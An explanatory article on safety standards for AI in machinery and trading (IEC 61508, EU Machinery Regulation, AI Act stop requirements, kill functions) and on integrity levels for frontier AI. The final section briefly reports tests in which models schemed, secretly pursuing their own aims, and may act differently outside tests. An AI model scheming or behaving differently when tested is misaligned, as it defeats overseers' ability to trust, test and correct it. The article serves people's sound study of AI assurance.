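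Voting on a draft of part 3 closed in May 2025, according to IEC (2025). The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date for the new edition. If TS 22440 is published later than that, engineers will have a standard that allows class II software but lacks the extra requirements for it.

### Machines that learn within limits

Machinery engineers already had a narrower document on machine learning, the technical report TR 22100-5 (ISO, 2021). It covers only machines that learn within specific limits. A robot that learns a faster way to stack boxes inside its fenced area would qualify. The report excludes AI in safety systems and machines that may go beyond their limits with unpredictable effects.

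The EU's Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, makes a similar limit compulsory from 20 January 2027. Under section 1.2.1 of its Annex III, control systems whose behaviour evolves and that can act with some autonomy must not make a machine act beyond its defined task and movement space. It must also be possible to correct the machine at all times. Where software performs a safety function, the system must record data on its safety-related decisions, and the data must remain available for a year.

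The regulation allows machine learning in safety functions, but Article 25 and Part A of Annex I require the manufacturer to involve an independent assessment body in approving any self-evolving safety function.

A designer can easily define a movement space for a robot arm by marking it on the floor and fitting switches at its edges. An AI agent that sends emails and runs code has no such boundary, and the regulation covers such an agent only if it is part of a machine.

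### Fail-safe plans, stop buttons and kill functions

The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, applies more widely, but its requirements on fail-safe design and stopping cover only *high-risk* systems. These include certain AI safety components used in products such as lifts and in the supply of water, gas and electricity. The workshop's purchasing agent would not normally count as high-risk.

Article 15(4) of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. Developers may achieve this with redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans, but a backup is not compulsory. Article 14(4)(e) requires that the people overseeing a system be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. A safe state is hard to identify for a robotaxi in a tunnel or an agent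 halfway through a series of payments, and the article does not explain how to find one.

These requirements were due to apply in August 2026, or in August 2027 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The new dates in the table come from The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

| EU law | Provision | Requirement | Applies from |
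|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation | Annex III, section 1.2.1 | A self-evolving machine stays within its task and movement space | 20 January 2027 |
| AI Act | Articles 14(4)(e) and 15(4) | People can halt a high-risk system safely, and it withstands faults | 2 December 2027 for listed uses; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| Delegated Regulation 2017/589 | Article 12 | A trading firm can cancel its open orders immediately | 3 January 2018 |

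The trading rule is the oldest and most precise. Under Article 12, a firm that trades by algorithm must be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at any or all of the exchanges it is connected to. It must also be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client responsible for each order. A firm with many AI agents would need similar records to stop the right one.

A kill function cancels open orders but does not undo completed trades, so it would not have removed the positions that Knight Capital had already built up. It would also have helped little if the faulty server had kept sending new orders. Article 15 therefore adds controls that apply before each order is sent, much as the American market access rule does. These include maximum order values and a limit on how many times a strategy can repeat. Once a strategy reaches that limit, the system must switch it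 off until a designated member of staff turns it on again.

### Should AI be part of the safety function?

Michael Kindermann, head of functional safety at the sensor manufacturer Pepperl+Fuchs, told other safety engineers in a mailing-list message that if he used AI in a safety function today, he would have to explain after an accident why he had taken the risk (Kindermann, 2025, *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI*). One day, he wrote, he might have to explain why he had not used it. Some of his colleagues think that day will never come, while others think it has already come for simpler applications.

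The main argument for keeping AI out of safety functions is that the evidence for its safety is weak. The IET recommends caution where possible harm is severe and uncertainty remains, and warns that AI makes a system more complex, which can reduce safety. A conventional function that engineers can fully specify is easier to review, such as the small circuits added to the Therac-25.

But some hazards are hard to detect without AI. Flehmig and colleagues note that a conventional controller may be unable to process images reliably. ISO/IEC considers AI relevant to safety functions because it may offer new ways to reduce risk. If engineers reject every function they cannot fully specify, they may leave people with no protection against some hazards.

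Suppose a light barrier stops a robot when somebody enters its fenced area, but cannot detect a person who is already inside when the robot restarts. If the robot restarts with someone inside once in ten years, an AI camera that detects four out of five people would reduce this to once in 50 years. A fivefold reduction is too small for even the lowest integrity level, but the camera is still worth having.

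Now suppose the company removes the light barrier because the camera also watches the entrance. If the barrier failed once in 1,000 entries and the camera misses one person in five, the robot will be 200 times as likely to fail to stop when someone enters. The camera makes the robot safer only if the barrier stays, so the camera should be able to stop the robot but never to override the barrier or restart the robot. Even then, frequent false stops might tempt staff to switch the camera off.

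The draft third edition of IEC 61508 does not cover a system that can make the risk tolerable on its own and needs less than the lowest integrity level. Kindermann reports that some engineers would regulate such modest risk reduction lightly. He would still ask AI developers how they manage requirements and versions, and what proof they have that the idea works.

### Integrity levels for frontier AI

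Frontier AI systems, the most capable general-purpose models, have no equivalent of IEC 61508. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) point out in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* that standards for cars and aircraft software can define how much assurance a given risk requires. Frontier developers have to decide this for themselves.

Some AI developers already use numbered levels, such as Anthropic's AI Safety Levels and Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) call these a "potential analogue" of safety integrity levels and propose equivalent industry standards as a direction for research. They do not define such levels or calculate one for a model, and they acknowledge that safety engineers have long had reservations about integrity levels.

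A safety integrity level limits how often a particular safeguard may fail, whereas a frontier developer's level depends mainly on what a model can do, such as help somebody make a weapon, and on the precautions needed as a result. The developer's level is closer to a classification of the hazard, and sets no maximum probability that the precautions will fail.

One result that Feakins and colleagues cite does look like a risk reduction factor. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, reported that a training method cut scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims, from over 10% to under 1% in test scenarios. Taken at face value, that is more than a tenfold reduction, enough for the lowest integrity level. But a model may behave differently in situations the tests did not include. To turn the result into an integrity level, engineers would have to define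 the demand on the safeguard, count its failures in conditions like those of real use, and repeat the count whenever the model changed.
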